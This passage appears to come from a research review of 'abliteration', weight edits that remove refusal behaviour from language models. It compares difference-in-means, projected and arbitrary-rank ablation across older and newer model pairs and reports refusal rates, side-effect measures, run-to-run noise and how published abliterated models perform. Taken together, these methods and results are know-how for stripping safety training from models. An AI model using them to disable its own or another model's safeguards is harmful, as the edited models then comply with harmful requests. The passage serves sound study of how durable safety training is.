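Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics and refusal may overlap. The evidence for this is weak, since Heretic barely changed Mistral-7B's GSM8K score and the other two programs barely changed Yi's. GSM8K may instead be sensitive to any damage to a model, because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time solves about 82% of the problems, but at 98% per step it solves only about 67%.

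### Why a low KL divergence is not enough

Heretic and the 2024 selection rule both limit side effects by measuring the KL divergence on harmless prompts, but only at the first token of the reply. The 2024 and 2025 results show that this value predicts losses in arithmetic accuracy poorly.

| Edited model | Source | First-token KL divergence | Change in GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Arditi and colleagues | 0.069 | −6.3 |
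| Llama-2 13B | Arditi and colleagues | 0.092 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Young | 0.043 | −4.47 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Young | 0.248 | −18.81 |
| Mistral-7B | Young | 0.317 | −0.15 |

In both studies, a model with a lower divergence lost more performance than one with a higher divergence. An edit can leave the first word of an answer unchanged and still disrupt a calculation 50 tokens later. It can also make a model start with "Here" instead of "Sure", which raises the divergence without making the answer worse.

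*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tests this on 56 modified models and finds almost no correlation between first-token divergence and the change in capability (−0.03). A measure that covers whole replies did better. It takes the original model's answers to harmless prompts and averages, over all their tokens,

log p(original) − log p(edited)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token. This had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in capability, so models that drifted further from the original tended to lose more. It is still only a rough guide, and a developer who cares about arithmetic or coding has to test those abilities directly.

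### Five pairs of older and newer models

Heretic's developer has claimed that abliteration with a single direction is easy on older models but often difficult on newer ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth had 7 and 4 billion. For each model, a search of the same nominal length selected the edited version with the fewest keyword refusals among those with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1. WildGuard then judged replies to 972 harmful prompts that the searches had not used.

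The table shows the share of these prompts that each model refused. Young also tested the projected variant with the post-norm adjustment. Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) adjusts each output matrix until harmful prompts produce outputs similar to those for harmless prompts. It does not estimate a direction.

| Model | Unedited | Difference-in-means | Projected variant | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 47.4% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
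| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 33.5% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 32.8% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 18.9% |

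Difference-in-means removed much less refusal in this study than in 2024. It cut refusals by more than half in Mistral-Small-3.2, by about a sixth in Qwen3.8-27B and not at all in Gemma-4-31B. However, the study did not directly test the 2024 method on newer models. It used Heretic's version, which leaves the embedding unedited and searches for the direction, strength and layers. The prompts, the judge and the limit on side effects also differed.

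The strict limit on KL divergence only partly explains the failure on Gemma-4-31B. On the prompts used for the search, refusal fell below 98% only in versions with a KL divergence of at least 3, thirty times the limit. But ARA left the same model refusing only 0.6% of the test prompts, so a weight edit can remove almost all of its refusals. The direction may have been a poor estimate, perhaps because of a few very large coordinates, or one direction may not have been enough. The model's post-norm design also weakens the edit. Young did not test which of these caused the failure.

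The comparison gives mixed support to the claim that newer models are harder to edit. After editing with difference-in-means, the newer model still refused more often in every pair except Mistral Small. Some newer models already refused more before the edit, which explains part of the gap. In the larger Qwen pair, the difference was 13.1 points before the edit and 26.9 after it. The OLMo pair gives clearer evidence, because the two original models refused almost equally often and the edited ones differed by 34.8 points. After editing with ARA, the newer model refused much more often in the larger Qwen pair but much less often in the Gemma pair.

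The choice of prompts could also reverse the result. Averaged over the three methods that remove directions, the newer Gemma kept 4.7 points more refusal than the older one across all the prompts. It kept 49.3 points more on the 200 prompts about malicious code, which Young had compiled, but 6.8 points less on the 772 prompts from public collections.

Even when a newer model does resist the edit, better safety training may not be the reason, because the models in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training data. The edits also had the benefit of significantly reducing refusals of 350 harmless prompts in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the failed edit of Gemma-4-31B.

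### Variation between runs

Heretic's search is partly random, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* includes only one run for each method on each of the larger models. From the repeated searches on the small pair, ten in all, Young estimated the standard deviation of a single result as

σ = √(sum of d² / 2n)

where d is the difference between the two runs and n is the number of repeated searches. This gave 9.2 percentage points, and the largest difference between two runs was 25.2 points.

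A deviation of 9.2 points is much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. For Qwen3.8-27B after difference-in-means, the 95% interval for prompt sampling is 71.4% to 76.9%, but another search could easily have given 65% or 83%. The fall from 89.9% to 74.3% is only 1.7 times the deviation, so its size is uncertain. The fall in Mistral-Small-3.2 is almost five times the deviation, which makes it much harder to attribute to a lucky search.

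Each edited model comes from its own search, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. The study treats differences above 25.9 points, twice the unrounded standard deviation, as exceeding this noise. With difference-in-means, the larger Qwen pair (26.9 points) and the OLMo pair (34.8) are above that threshold, but the Gemma pair (16.4) is not. In the small pair, ARA left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer model on the first run and no difference on the second.

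These thresholds assume that larger models vary as much across repeated searches as the models with 4 and 7 billion parameters used to measure that variation, but they may vary more or less. Variation may also shrink when refusal is close to 0% or 100%. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the 61.4-point difference between the two OLMo models after the projected edit was the only one of the 16 comparisons between older and newer large models that still exceeded the noise.

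Repeating the search would not correct errors made by the judge, WildGuard, and no person checked its labels. The Allen Institute for AI made both WildGuard and the OLMo models, and it trained the OLMo models partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. This could bias the labels, but a second judge from another developer gave a similar result for this pair. Averaged over the direction-based methods, the newer OLMo kept 36.9 points more refusal than the older one by WildGuard's labels and 32.3 points more by the second judge's.

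### Public releases

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also evaluates eight abliterated models that other people published, based on five of the models the study itself edited. WildGuard classified 6.4% of their replies to the harmful prompts as refusals. Four of the eight refused less than the study's own best version of the same original model, and these four kept average capability scores within one point of the original's. Their answers to harmless prompts differed more from the original's than those of the study's best versions did.

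A determined person would face at most as much refusal as remained in the study's own models, since they could run more than one search and let the KL divergence exceed 0.1. The eight releases are not a random sample, because people probably publish their more successful attempts. Keyword matching would have missed much of that success. Applied to full replies, it counted 22.9% of them as refusals, more than three times WildGuard's figure, and the two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.18).
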